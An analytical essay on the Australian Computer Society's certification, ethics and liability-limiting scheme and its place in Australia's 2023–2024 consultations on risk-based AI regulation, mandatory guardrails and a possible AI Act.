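# The Australian Computer Society on AI regulation: Safe and Responsible AI and the mandatory guardrails

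## The ACS and the professional accountability of computing practitioners

The Australian Computer Society (ACS) is the professional association for information technology workers in Australia. It is more than sixty years old and has branches in every state and territory. It certifies practitioners, accredits university computing degrees, assesses the skills of technology workers who want to migrate to Australia, and lobbies governments. It has also taken part in the national debate on AI regulation since 2023, when the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened the first of two consultations on the subject. In that debate, the ACS argues for professional accountability, meaning that individual practitioners should meet standards of competence and conduct and face consequences when they breach them.

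In a media release of 15 July, the ACS (2026) claimed to represent over 41,000 technology professionals. An unconfirmed figure for January 2024 is higher, at over 47,000. The difference is consistent with the 2024–25 financial year results, in which the ACS (2025) reported that total membership fell 14.7%, largely because it lost complimentary members after changes to its systems. The decline therefore probably overstates how many paying members left. The ACS calls itself the voice of the technology sector, but its members make up only roughly 4% of the more than 1 million technology workers employed in the 2024 financial year, according to the ACS's *Australia's Digital Pulse 2025* (2025).

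In its *Annual Report 2024 / 2025* (2025), written for the International Federation for Information Processing, a world federation of computing societies, the ACS described itself as promoting the responsible use of generative AI at work, with attention to bias and accountability. It also said it was trying to influence government policy so that Australian technology becomes more innovative and competitive. A second motive for its interest in AI policy appears in its published questions and answers about certification, where it tells employers that professionalism may spare the sector the "regulatory impositions" that came to financial planning, banking and construction. This is only one line of marketing copy, but it suggests that the ACS sees voluntary standards partly as a way to avoid heavier regulation, which is relevant when reading its comments on proposed laws.

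### Ethics, certification and discipline

Every ACS member, certified or not, is subject to the Code of Professional Ethics that the ACS (2023) adopted on 14 March 2023. The code groups members' duties under honesty, trustworthiness and respect. Some duties, such as contributing to "the greater good", are so general that it is hard to imagine anyone breaching them. Others are more specific. The ACS expects members to turn down work they lack the skills for, speak up when they detect unprofessional conduct, identify and reduce the risks their work creates for other people, and avoid unfair discrimination in the design of systems.

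The code does not mention AI. For most purposes it hardly needs to, because a member who knowingly builds a hiring tool that screens out women could breach the discrimination rule whatever technique the tool uses. The ACS's *Professional Ethics, Conduct and Complaints* shows how the code applies through AI case studies, adapted from real cases in a 2019 discussion paper by CSIRO, the national science agency. A companion Code of Professional Conduct is under review.

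Certification is optional and open only to ACS members. In the ACS's *Inside certification* (2026), its skills manager, Bessie Holland, described two levels. Certified Technologist is for people at an earlier stage who can show solid technical ability, and Certified Professional is for experienced practitioners who have led people or run complex projects. Applicants send in a CV, qualifications and evidence of past work, and name two referees. Assessors compare all this with the Skills Framework for the Information Age (SFIA), a catalogue of computing skills with seven levels of responsibility, and may ring the applicant to clear up doubts. There is no exam. Holland called the process a "peer-review style assessment", which seems fair, but it assesses the applicant's career. Both levels are deliberately technology-neutral, so a client can learn from the certificate that someone is an experienced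 professional, but little about whether that person can test a machine-learning system for bias.

To keep the title, a Certified Professional must complete 30 hours of continuing professional development a year, and a Certified Technologist must complete 20. Courses, conferences, reading and audio all count. If a member misses the target, the certification lapses automatically, but a member whose certification lapsed within the past three months can restore it by entering the missing hours.

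Discipline starts with a complaint, and anyone can make one, including people who are not members and were never the practitioner's client. The ACS (2023) laid down the later steps in its National Regulations:

- The Disciplinary Hearing Panel gives both sides at least 21 days' notice of a hearing, and the complainant must send the accused member any documents at least seven days before it.
- Both sides and the panel must first try to settle the matter without a hearing.
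- At the hearing the complainant presents the evidence, and the member may cross-examine. If the panel finds the evidence too thin, it dismisses the complaint at that point.
- Otherwise the member answers and may call witnesses. The panel then decides whether the complainant has proved the case and what disciplinary action to take.
- On appeal, a second panel reviews how the first one handled the matter. It does not hear the complaint afresh.

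The complaints procedure is formal, much like that of a small court. Complainants do most of the work, as they must assemble and present the case, although the ACS covers their reasonable out-of-pocket expenses if the complaint ends in disciplinary action. Hearings are closed to outsiders. The best test of the system would be how many complaints the ACS upholds each year and what happens to the members concerned, but its public web page on complaints does not give the number upheld. The effect of any penalty is also limited, because the ACS does not license computing practitioners and a member it disciplines can keep working in the field.

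### The Professional Standards Scheme

Certified Professionals, but not Certified Technologists, take on further accountability that has legal force. It comes from a bargain between Australian governments and the professions. According to the Professional Standards Councils (2025), insurers were withdrawing in the 1980s and 1990s from professional indemnity cover, the insurance that pays when a professional's mistake costs a client money. Clients faced either more expensive services or uninsured practitioners. Cover became even harder to find after the insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, and the remaining states and territories passed laws like the one New South Wales had passed in 1994. Under these laws, an association agrees to raise and enforce its members' standards, and in return the law caps the damages its members can owe.

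The Councils are the eight statutory bodies, one for each state and territory, that approve these schemes. They supervise the associations, which supervise their members. A scheme can run for up to five years, or six with an extension, before the association has to apply again. The ACS had its first scheme approved in 2010. The current one began on 1 January 2025 and runs to the end of 2029.

The ACS enrols every Certified Professional automatically unless it grants an exemption. Participants must:

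- follow the ACS codes and complete their 30 hours of professional development;
- file a declaration each year about their work and insurance;
- hold indemnity insurance that meets ACS standards, if they provide professional services;
- tell outside clients, in an approved form of words, that their liability may be limited;
- report relevant claims and settlements to the ACS, and cooperate if it selects them for a compliance review.

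The scheme's legal text, the ACS's *The Australian Computer Society Incorporated Professional Standards Scheme* (2025), sets the cap. Suppose a court finds that a Certified Professional's bad advice cost a client $3 million. If the practitioner can show the court an insurance policy that meets ACS standards, covers this kind of liability and pays at least $2 million, the practitioner owes $2 million and the client bears the remaining $1 million. Without such a policy, the practitioner owes the full $3 million. The cap would make no difference to a $500,000 loss. It applies to each single cause of action, and a practitioner who takes on bigger jobs can ask the ACS for a higher cap.

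Some people benefit from the scheme without being certified. Under the Queensland Government's *Professional Standards (Australian Computer Society Incorporated Professional Standards Scheme) Notice 2024* (2024), the scheme also applies to the employees and partners of a person it covers, and to the officers of a company it covers. It excludes anyone who is entitled to join the ACS but has not done so, which gives those people a reason to join.

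The Professional Standards Councils counted 1,645 ACS participants in 2024–25. Technology Decisions' *Professional Standards Scheme certification for ACS* quoted the Councils' chair, John Vines, as saying the previous scheme would cover 1,300 Certified Professionals. That scheme began in January 2019, and the Councils' *Certificate presented to ACS* records a ceremony for it on 14 February of that year, so the estimate dates from about then. The current figure is roughly a quarter higher than that estimate after six years, which is respectable growth, but the scheme still covers few practitioners. Participants are about 4% of the 41,000 members the ACS claimed in 2026, and fewer than two in a thousand of a million technology workers. The Councils' largest scheme, for chartered accountants, had 32,808 participants. The number of ACS Certified Professionals will be somewhat above 1,645, because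 those with an exemption fall outside the scheme.

### Recognition for AI practitioners

The ACS wants to apply this thinking to AI. When it welcomed the federal government's plan for an Office of AI in July 2026, its chief executive, Prins Ralston, said that AI, like cyber security, is an area where "nationally consistent professional recognition" helps make technology work for people. The president, Beau Tydd, added that funding should support skills and professional development as well as regulation and standards-setting, because rules are of little use without people who can apply them.

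Ralston did not say what recognition would involve, but the comparison with cyber security gives a fair idea. The ACS has offered a cyber security version of both certifications since September 2017. For the higher one, an applicant must work mainly in security and show deep ability in four listed skills, such as penetration testing or information assurance, at level five or above on the SFIA scale. The ACS also leads a consortium, CyberPath, that is writing a national framework of cyber security roles. In a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, the ACS asked for wider use of skills frameworks like SFIA and for a modular system of recognising skills. An AI equivalent would presumably give employers a shared description of what an AI engineer or auditor should be able to do, and a credential to look for. This would fix one weakness of the present certificates, which do not specifically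 cover AI skills.

None of that amounts to a licence. The July 2026 release contains no call for compulsory registration or for barring uncertified people from AI work. One media release is not enough to establish whether the ACS has ever asked for either.

Its British counterpart, BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society), has gone further in public. It published a report on trust in AI in October 2025. According to the Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025), BCS recommended making professional registration an essential condition for all public sector technology roles, particularly high-impact ones. In a YouGov survey of over 2,000 UK adults for the report, 82% agreed that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered and held to independent standards. I would expect most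 people to agree with a proposition worded that way, and fewer might have agreed if the question had mentioned cost or a smaller pool of recruits. Only 50% thought an independent body such as BCS should uphold the standards.

The BCS proposal is still much milder than the regime for doctors, because a government can set a hiring condition for its own staff without making it illegal for anyone else to write software. But people who want those jobs would have to meet the condition, whereas the ACS model is currently voluntary.

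### Weaknesses of the model

The obvious problem with voluntary membership is that a careless or dishonest developer can stay out of the ACS, and then neither the code nor the disciplinary panel applies. The people who volunteer for certification are probably, on average, those who least need oversight. The scheme also has a gap that matters for AI, because the ACS may exempt employees who provide only internal technology services for organisations that sell none to outside clients. It gives the example of an IT manager at a manufacturer, school or hospital. These employees keep their ethical and training duties, but the insurance and client-disclosure requirements are designed for consultants. A hospital that sets up a diagnostic tool with its own staff could fall largely outside those requirements.

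The cap on liability also takes money from a badly injured client and leaves it with the practitioner or the insurer. The Professional Standards Councils reply that the limits leave enough compensation for the vast majority of claims, that caps help keep insurance available and affordable, and that associations have to improve standards in exchange. The Councils run the system, so they are hardly neutral, but I think the core of their reply is right for ordinary consulting work. A small business that loses $200,000 to a botched project is better off suing an insured practitioner with capped liability than an uninsured one with unlimited liability and no money. Practitioners must also hold the insurance to get the cap.

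The reply is weaker for larger losses, and weaker still when the person harmed is not the client. Someone wrongly refused a job or loan because of a faulty screening system never sees the disclosure statement and may never learn who built the system. They can complain to the ACS only if they find out the builder's name and the builder is a member.

Finally, the ACS has a financial interest in a national system of recognition for AI workers, which could bring it members, fees and assessment work. Certification requires membership, and in June 2023 ordinary membership cost $374 a year, with another $346.50 to apply for certification. If all 1,645 scheme participants paid that membership fee, it would come to about $615,000 a year. That is a significant sum for a society that reported a surplus of $4.1 million in 2024–25, but the ACS probably does not depend on it. The ACS named uncertainty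 over federal migration policy, which drives demand for its skills assessments, as the biggest risk to its income. Doctors' and lawyers' bodies have similar interests, and having one does not make the ACS's argument wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence that certified practitioners build safer systems. So far, the ACS's case rests mostly on the claim that employers and clients trust certified practitioners more.

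## The 2023 discussion paper and risk-based regulation

On 1 June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*. The Department asked where existing law failed to cover the risks of AI and what the government should do about the gaps. According to *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, the Department was concerned about deepfakes, misinformation and algorithmic discrimination. It also noted that relatively few Australian organisations had adopted AI, and it hoped the right regulation would raise public trust.

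The Department asked the public 20 questions, all listed in Cornwalls' *Mind the Gap* (2023). Seven concerned risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The Department asked whether people supported the idea, what its limits were, and whether it should be voluntary or compulsory. It also asked whether any rules should apply to developers, which build AI systems, or deployers, which put them to use.

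### How the draft tiers worked

The Department included a draft scheme for comment. North (2023), in *Calculated risk*, described it as modelled on the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. Mellis and Thomas (2023), in *An AI balancing act*, set out its three tiers, and Sidley and North summarised the duties.

| Tier | Impact | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, shopping recommendations, general chatbots | Basic self-assessment, user training, internal monitoring and records |
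| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Loan assessments, hiring tools, chatbots for emergency services | Fuller self-assessment, meaningful human involvement, recurring training, frequent monitoring |
| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars | Independent expert assessment, external audits, human sign-off on certain decisions |

The tier depends on the use, so the same technology can fall into more than one. A chatbot that directs shoppers to the returns desk would be low risk, while one that directs people to emergency services would be medium risk.

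A spam filter would fall in the bottom tier, which was meant to be light. If the filter traps a genuine email, the user can usually recover it from the junk folder, so the harm is small and reversible. The company running the filter would assess it itself, show staff how to use it and keep some records. A surgical robot's wrong cut may be permanent, so outside experts would assess the robot's likely impact and external auditors would check how it performed. The draft also included duties to tell people when AI materially affects them and to explain its decisions, with the standard varying by tier.

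Organisations would work out their own risk tier, as Mellis and Thomas described the process. Self-assessment costs little, but it lets the organisation that would save the most from a lower rating decide how risky its product is. The boundaries between tiers are also unclear. The low tier covers minor, passing harm and the medium tier covers serious, lasting harm, so neither clearly covers a system that could do serious harm for a short time, such as one that wrongly freezes thousands of bank accounts for a day.

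Unlike the EU, the Department did not propose a tier of banned uses, but it asked separately whether Australia should ban any. It mentioned social scoring (rating people on their behaviour) and some facial recognition as candidates.

### Objections to the tiers

The Gradient Institute, an independent non-profit that researches and audits AI systems, thought the tiers would manage risks badly. Its submission to the Department, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (McCalman, Caetano and colleagues, 2023), gave two reasons. First, risk has more than one dimension, since a system may be very likely to discriminate but very unlikely to spread misinformation. Second, a control that works against one risk may do nothing about another.

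The draft gave hiring tools and emergency chatbots, both in the medium tier, the same general list of duties, although their main dangers differ. A hiring tool might quietly reject good applicants because of their race or sex, which an employer could detect by comparing results across groups. An emergency chatbot might send someone with chest pain to the wrong service, which testers could detect by trying it on realistic cases. Human sign-off raises a similar problem in the high tier, because it makes sense before a robot starts an operation, but a self-driving car cannot wait for permission to brake. The Department partly recognised this. As North noted, it would have required sign-off only for certain decisions, and it acknowledged that human oversight could be too burdensome where AI works at scale.

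McCalman and colleagues expected the mismatch to leave some risks uncontrolled while organisations paid for controls that did not help. They also predicted duplication, because a medical AI system would have to satisfy both the medical regulator and the new AI rules, which might conflict. And a developer could escape AI rules by redesigning its product so that it no longer counted as AI. The Department's broad definition made that harder because, as Cornwalls pointed out, it covered even simple rules-based algorithms, but it would also bring a lot of ordinary software under the rules.

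The Actuaries Institute, the professional body for specialists in financial risk, made much the same case. In its *AI Regulation*, Chris Dolman, who led the institute's response, called the draft a "very blunt, broad, vaguely defined" scheme. He still thought risk-based regulation could work if the government went about it differently. It would first list the specific risks that AI creates or worsens, then list possible controls, and then match the two case by case, using a control only where the reduction in risk justified its cost.

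These two submissions should not count as independent confirmation of each other, because Dolman helped write Gradient's submission and it referred readers to the actuaries for the detailed argument.

Both institutes wanted the law to focus on outcomes. If loan software discriminates, anti-discrimination law should apply whether the bank used a neural network or a spreadsheet. They asked the government to explain and update existing laws, with help from a new central body of experts. This approach is more precise than three tiers but harder to follow. A small business can read a short table quickly, but it might need a lawyer to learn how privacy, consumer and discrimination law each apply to its software. Dolman acknowledged that practitioners often lacked guidance on existing law, and wanted the government to fix that before legislating again in areas that already had rules.

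The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), a learned academy of experts in applied science, supported the tiers. In its *Submission to the Supporting Safe and Responsible AI Practices Discussion Paper consultation* (2023), ATSE called them "fundamentally the right approach" and approved of the way the regulatory burden grew with the impact of the AI. It still asked for several changes, in part because the draft classed recruiting software as medium risk. An employer that hires the wrong person because of a faulty tool suffers some inconvenience and cost, but an applicant whom such tools repeatedly reject can lose income and opportunities, and perhaps their health.

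ATSE proposed that people affected by a system and experts in AI ethics should help to classify it, judging it by its actual results rather than its developer's intentions. It also wanted operators of medium-risk systems to report results across all their decisions. This is probably the best idea in the submission, because overall figures can reveal whether a tool rejects women more often than men, which a rejected applicant cannot learn from an explanation of one decision. ATSE also asked the Department to apply graded rules to systems still in development and to consider how sensitive a system's data is.

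These amendments go some way towards the critics' position. If risk depends on the sensitivity of data as well as the severity of impact, it no longer fits on a single scale, which was Gradient's first complaint. ATSE also did not explain how one set of duties could suit every system in a tier. The tiers are easiest to defend at the bottom, where systems such as spam filters would face few duties, and hardest in the middle, where very different tools share the same duties.

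### The most capable models

Gradient's second objection concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. McCalman and colleagues thought that an early, unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost certainly a frontier model and that the older GPT-3 almost certainly was not.

McCalman and colleagues argued that regulators who sort AI by use would look for the dangers of frontier models too late. A regulator can judge a number-plate reader by the one job it does, but a frontier model has no fixed job. Its abilities emerge as developers train it with more computing power, and the developers can neither predict all of them nor be sure of finding them before release. McCalman and colleagues cited research suggesting that language models could already help people make chemical weapons. If a model has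 such an ability, someone may eventually trigger it, however harmless the intended use.

They concluded that governments should regulate how companies develop these models, as they do with medicines, and make developers show that a model is safe before releasing it. Because the harm could cross borders, they wanted Australia to help write global safety standards and suggested that it sponsor a resolution at the United Nations.

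If nobody can be sure of finding every dangerous ability, no developer can prove that a model has none, so a strict reading of the rule would block every frontier model, which McCalman and colleagues did not want. To make the rule workable, regulators would have to accept strong evidence instead of proof, as medicines regulators do. McCalman and colleagues left the choice of threshold to future standards.

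They also slightly overstated the case when they said the draft did not address the issue. The Department had asked how a risk-based approach might apply to large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but it did not offer an answer, and the draft tiers did not contain one.

### The government's interim response

The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals, and had heard from 345 people at virtual town halls and over 200 at roundtables.

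The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) records broad agreement among submissions that companies' voluntary commitments were insufficient for systems capable of causing harm. The government reached a similar conclusion. It found that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it occurred, and it promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings. It was less definite about the outcome, undertaking in one passage to consider what mandatory safeguards were appropriate and in another whether they were appropriate at all.

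Respondents also agreed that regulation should depend on risk, but differed on how. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer groups and academics were more likely to want new ones. Some respondents doubted that risk categories could capture risks that vary with context, and some expected organisations to underestimate the risk of their own systems.

The government kept the risk-based principle but did not adopt the three tiers. It said the categories and the right controls for each needed more work, and its plans distinguished only between high-risk and low-risk settings. This left unclear how it would regulate hiring and loan software, which had been in the middle tier. The government also accepted that frontier models might need specific obligations, a clear success for Gradient's second argument, although it noted that companies were not developing such models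 in Australia. The critics made slower progress on the first argument. When the Department published fuller criteria for high-risk AI later in 2024, the Actuaries Institute called them a "substantial improvement" on the general approach of 2023.

In the meantime, the government asked the National AI Centre, a federal body that supports AI adoption, to work with industry on a voluntary AI Safety Standard. It also began work on voluntary labels and watermarks for AI-generated material, and set up a temporary expert advisory group to help develop options for the guardrails. Respondents had urged a permanent body, which the government said it might consider later. The academy ATSE welcomed the government's response in *Safe and Responsible AI report welcome but action can start today* (2024) but pressed for swift action.

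### The ACS's position

The ACS had made a submission to the consultation, and it welcomed the interim response on the day it came out. In *Federal government makes important step in embracing AI* (2024), it called the risk-based approach an important step towards gaining the benefits of AI. Its interim chief executive, Josh Griggs, said he looked forward to working with the expert group, which he said should prioritise a "holistic approach". He also said the ACS's submission had highlighted the need for "consistent and co-ordinated" regulation.

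That account of the submission comes from one sentence in a later ACS media release. It shows what the ACS wanted to emphasise in January 2024, but the submission may have covered much more.

The call for consistency relates to one of Gradient's objections, that AI rules would duplicate or contradict the rules of each sector. A government could seek consistency by writing one set of rules for the whole economy or by getting existing regulators to work together, and Griggs did not choose between them. The release also leaves open whether broad tiers can match controls to risks, whether hiring tools belong in a higher tier, and what to do about frontier models. These omissions are unsurprising in a response to a government announcement, but they mean that the ACS supported risk-based regulation only as a general principle, which almost everyone had already accepted.

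Griggs was more specific about help for people and businesses. He cited an ACS forecast that AI would change the roles of 75% of Australian workers, and asked for industry frameworks and skills development alongside "well designed legislation". The discussion paper excluded skills and the labour market, according to the Australian Government's description of it, so the ACS was trying to widen the debate. The government was already doing some of what the ACS asked for. The planned AI Safety Standard was an industry framework, and the 2023–24 budget included $34.5 million to continue graduate programs in AI and other emerging technologies.

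The ACS did not take up the part of the interim response closest to its own work on professional accountability. The government had suggested that guardrails might require organisations to make designated people responsible for AI safety, and might make training compulsory for developers and deployers in certain settings. Either rule could have created demand for the kind of certification the ACS offers, but Griggs mentioned neither.

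## The 2024 guardrails proposal and the question of an AI Act

In September 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The paper proposed ten guardrails, or legal duties, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI, and asked what kind of law should impose them. The Department's launch release (2024) gave the public four weeks to respond, until 4 October. On the day it published the paper, the Department also issued the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which businesses could follow while they waited for the mandatory rules.

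The interim response had found that existing laws did too little to prevent harm. The Department added that many of these laws apply only to the organisation using an AI system, even if the developer caused the problem. It therefore wanted the new duties to cover both.

### What counts as high-risk

In place of the 2023 tiers, the Department drew a single line around high-risk AI. An organisation would assess its own system by its intended and foreseeable uses, and consider the risk of harm to:

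- a person's human rights, where nothing justifies the interference;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar importance to them;
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

It would then consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. This last step would decide most cases, because almost any software could cause someone minor harm. The Department said organisations might look at the number of people affected, the likelihood of harm and how well any safeguards worked, but it set no threshold, so two companies with similar products could reach different answers.

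The EU and Canada had instead listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment. A list is easier to follow, but it can include harmless products and miss new high-risk ones. Facial recognition shows why the Department leaned towards principles. Using it to unlock a phone is not necessarily high-risk, but a shop that scans customers to catch thieves may threaten their privacy and expose them to discrimination. The Department asked whether it should also add a list and, as in 2023, whether Australia should ban some uses.

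The 2024 proposal had a separate category for general-purpose models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes. Because nobody can foresee all their uses, the Department proposed to apply the guardrails to every one of them. Developers would have to test these models for dangerous abilities by trying to elicit those abilities, and anyone training a state-of-the-art model that might develop them would have to tell the government.

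The Department's proposal was wider than what the Gradient Institute had asked for in 2023, because its definition would cover even a small model that can summarise emails and translate menus, as well as the most capable models. The Department did ask whether a threshold of computing power, such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOPS, should be used to identify risky models. Its glossary defined FLOPS as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, but thresholds that large make sense only as the total number of operations in a training run.

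The policy group Good Ancestors objected in *Mandatory Guardrails* that a single set of rules for all models, developers and deployers would probably over-regulate some, under-regulate others, or both. The Department had said it would tailor the guardrails to each system's risks, but it had not worked out how. The EU's approach looks better on this point because it puts some duties on all general-purpose models and adds more for those that pose systemic risks.

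### The ten guardrails applied to a hiring tool

If a software company sold a supermarket chain a tool that reads CVs and rejects applicants it rates as unsuitable for warehouse jobs, the tool would be high-risk under the 2024 proposal. The Department used almost the same example, saying that automated CV scanning can cut people off from work and discriminate against whole groups. It also cited a hiring program that Amazon abandoned because the program favoured men. The 2023 draft had put hiring tools in the middle tier, so the change largely gave the academy ATSE the stricter treatment it had wanted.

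It is less clear whether a tool is high-risk if it only ranks applicants and a recruiter makes the decision, because the Department's example was a tool that itself determines whether someone is suitable. But a recruiter with 2,000 applications may never open the CVs at the bottom of the ranking, which would leave those applicants no better off than if the software had rejected them. A sensible regulator would probably treat both tools as high-risk. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records is unlikely to qualify.

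The Department split the duties between developer and deployer according to which could best control each risk. For the hiring tool, the split would look roughly like this:

| Guardrail | Software company (developer) | Supermarket (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability process | Publish staff roles, policies and a plan for complying | Publish who oversees the tool in use |
| 2. Risk management | Find and reduce risks such as bias | Follow the developer's instructions and manage risks in its own hiring |
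| 3. Data and security | Check the quality and origin of training data, and store it securely | Check and protect any data it adds |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Test the tool before release and keep refining it | Watch for new risks in use |
| 5. Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can understand it and step in | Give the staff who oversee it the necessary skills |
| 6. Informing people | Build in labels for AI-generated content, where feasible | Tell applicants that AI helps to decide |
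| 7. Complaints | None specified | Give applicants a way to challenge a result |
| 8. Sharing information | Explain the tool's abilities, limits and risks | Report incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Records | Document the data, design and testing | Document how it uses the tool |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Show that the tool complies before anyone uses it | Possibly repeat the assessment after major changes |

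Testing is the duty most likely to expose a biased tool. The software company could feed it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Testing would be harder for the supermarket, which cannot see the training data and may not know how the tool works. But the supermarket sees who gets the jobs, so it might be the first to notice the tool rejecting older applicants. Guardrail 8 would then require the supermarket to tell the software company.

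The division is less clear if the supermarket retrains the tool on its own hiring records. It might then count as a developer, with the heavier set of duties. If the supermarket had mostly hired young men, the retrained tool could also learn to favour them. The Department had not decided how far a deployer could adapt a model before becoming a developer, and asked for advice. It noted that the EU sets the threshold at substantial modification.

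Applicants would gain most from guardrails 6 and 7. The supermarket would have to tell them it used the tool, run a complaints process, and give them enough information to make a meaningful challenge. They would have to complain to the same company that rejected them, though, and anyone who wanted compensation would still have to rely on other laws.

The conformity assessment is the weakest part of the scheme as drafted. The Department left open whether the developer, an outside firm or a public body would carry it out. If developers did it, the same company could decide whether its product was high-risk, test it and certify it as compliant. The records required under guardrail 9 would limit the damage only if a regulator had the power and staff to request them.

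### Who would enforce the guardrails

That depended on which of three legal options the government chose. The Department did not name a regulator for hiring tools, so part of the answer for the supermarket is guesswork.

Under the first option, the government would change existing laws sector by sector. The bodies that already administer discrimination and workplace law would be the most likely to enforce the rules for a hiring tool. Employers know these laws, and the government could proceed gradually and learn as it went. But the Department warned that the government could require checks before sale only where a law already allowed for them, as the law on medicines and medical devices does. Discrimination law mostly deals with harm after it happens, so the supermarket might face new duties while the software company faced few or none. Some regulators might also have too little money or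 expertise to deal with AI at all.

The second option was a framework law. Parliament would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once, then amend other laws to refer to the definitions. Until it did so for a given area, the guardrails would have no force there. The same regulators as under the first option would enforce them with their existing penalties. The main benefit would be consistency, since a bank's loan software and a supermarket's hiring tool would come under the same definitions. The gaps in existing regulators' powers would remain, so the software company might still escape regulation.

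The third option, an Australian AI Act, would make the guardrails binding across the economy. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would enforce them wherever existing law fell short. It could act against both the software company and the supermarket, and could require the conformity assessment before the tool went on sale. Any other law that already protected people as well or better would take precedence. The Department gave medical devices as a possible exemption. Hiring tools are less likely to be exempt, because discrimination law has no comparable system of checks before sale.

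The Department described the third option as the most consistent, but acknowledged that it could duplicate existing rules and that setting up a regulator would take time and money. It is the strongest option for the hiring tool because it is the only one certain to apply to the developer.

### Organisations and the people who work for them

None of the three options would do much to regulate individual practitioners. The Department said that staff might have particular roles, but accountability for following the guardrails would "sit at the organisational level". If the software company's tests showed that its tool rejected qualified women twice as often as equally qualified men, and an engineer deleted the results to meet a deadline, the regulator could pursue the company for breaching the guardrails. The engineer would answer only to the company, and could take a similar job elsewhere the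 next month.

The one exception is a freelancer who built and sold the tool alone. The draft definitions of developer and deployer included individuals, so the duties would apply to the freelancer personally, but as a business rather than as a member of a profession.

Holding the organisation responsible makes sense for most failures. The company sets the deadline and the testing budget, and it can afford to fix the tool. A rule aimed at individuals might encourage managers to blame a junior engineer. But organisational responsibility does not deal with people who are careless or dishonest wherever they work. That would take another mechanism, such as licensing or a professional body's disciplinary system. The ACS's Professional Standards Scheme is one, though it covers only a small minority of technology workers.

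The guardrails would have required organisations to document staff training and to ensure that the people overseeing a high-risk system were qualified enough to interpret its output and understand its limits. The Department did not say what qualification would be enough, so an employer could have met the requirement with a short in-house course or an outside certificate.

The Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* lists the ACS's submission to a Senate inquiry on adopting AI as number 56. A search did not find the text of that submission or any ACS submission to the Department's consultation, so it is unknown what the ACS told either body about high-risk AI, practitioners or an AI Act.

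### The dispute over an AI Act

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 300 submissions, according to its *Published responses*. The industry minister, Ed Husic, found overwhelming support for regulating high-risk AI but sharp disagreement about how. In *Time-Consuming and Costly*, a report for the Sydney Morning Herald, Swan (2024) wrote that human rights organisations, media companies and many academic institutions wanted a standalone Act like the EU's, but Atlassian, a large Australian software company, and the country's four biggest banks did not.

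The Australian Academy of Science (2024) supported an AI Act because developers need consistent rules across the economy. It thought an independent regulator would help provide them, and that a single law would be easier to adapt as the technology changed. It admitted that the main drawback of an Act was that it would take longer than the other options, and that the guardrails would lose much of their value if they arrived late.

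ACCAN, which represents consumers of phone and internet services, argued in its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) that a single AI Act would set minimum rules for government and business, and that particular sectors could add their own where needed. It also wanted an independent regulator with enough resources to enforce the guardrails. Per Capita, a think tank, was more specific in its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), which asked for an AI Commissioner and a published list of high-risk settings.

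The Law Council of Australia, the national body for lawyers, was more cautious. In *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in High-risk Settings* (2024), it thought compulsory guardrails could reduce harm and preferred them to a comprehensive AI Act "at this early stage". It argued that the law had to be flexible because the technology was changing quickly and many organisations were still testing it. It saw merit in limiting AI-specific laws to high-risk uses and general-purpose models until there was more evidence from Australia and overseas.

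This is closer to the Academy's position than it appears. The Act in the Department's third option would also have covered only high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Law Council may have had in mind something broader, like the EU's law, which bans some uses and imposes transparency duties on some lower-risk ones. An Act containing the ten guardrails and little else might have addressed much of the Law Council's concern, though it would still have been harder to change than guidance from regulators.

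The Tech Council of Australia, an industry group that includes Atlassian and the design company Canva, opposed both an overarching Act and a single AI regulator. As Swan reported, it said a new regulator would be costly and slow to set up. It also expected AI expertise to collect in one agency while the others neglected to build their own. Its members had an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its point about expertise is good, because a workplace regulator will encounter hiring software whether or not an AI regulator exists. The Department replied that a central regulator could share what it learned. That seems right, though existing regulators would still need some staff who could use the help.

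The argument about delay is harder to settle. An Act needs a full bill and a regulator before it has any effect, whereas a minister could start amending a single law straight away. But the Department thought the sector-by-sector route might take longer to cover the whole economy, because each agency would have to find the gaps in its laws and wait for Parliament to fill them. The choice was between some protection fairly soon in a few sectors and wider protection later. Job applicants would have been better off waiting for the Act if hiring was not among the first sectors.

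### The Senate committee's recommendation

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, which had received the ACS's submission, favoured an Act. It delivered its final report on 26 November 2024, according to *Increased AI regulation* (Burrett, Gordon and colleagues, 2024), a briefing by the law firm MinterEllison. The first recommendation in the committee's report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), was a new, dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy, in line with the Department's third option.

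The committee wanted to define high-risk AI using both principles and a non-exhaustive list of uses. The list would give businesses some certainty, and the principles could cover uses that nobody had thought of. This is a sensible compromise, but the committee also wanted the list to include general-purpose models such as large language models. Listing a model as if it were a use would make an ordinary chatbot high-risk regardless of what people did with it.

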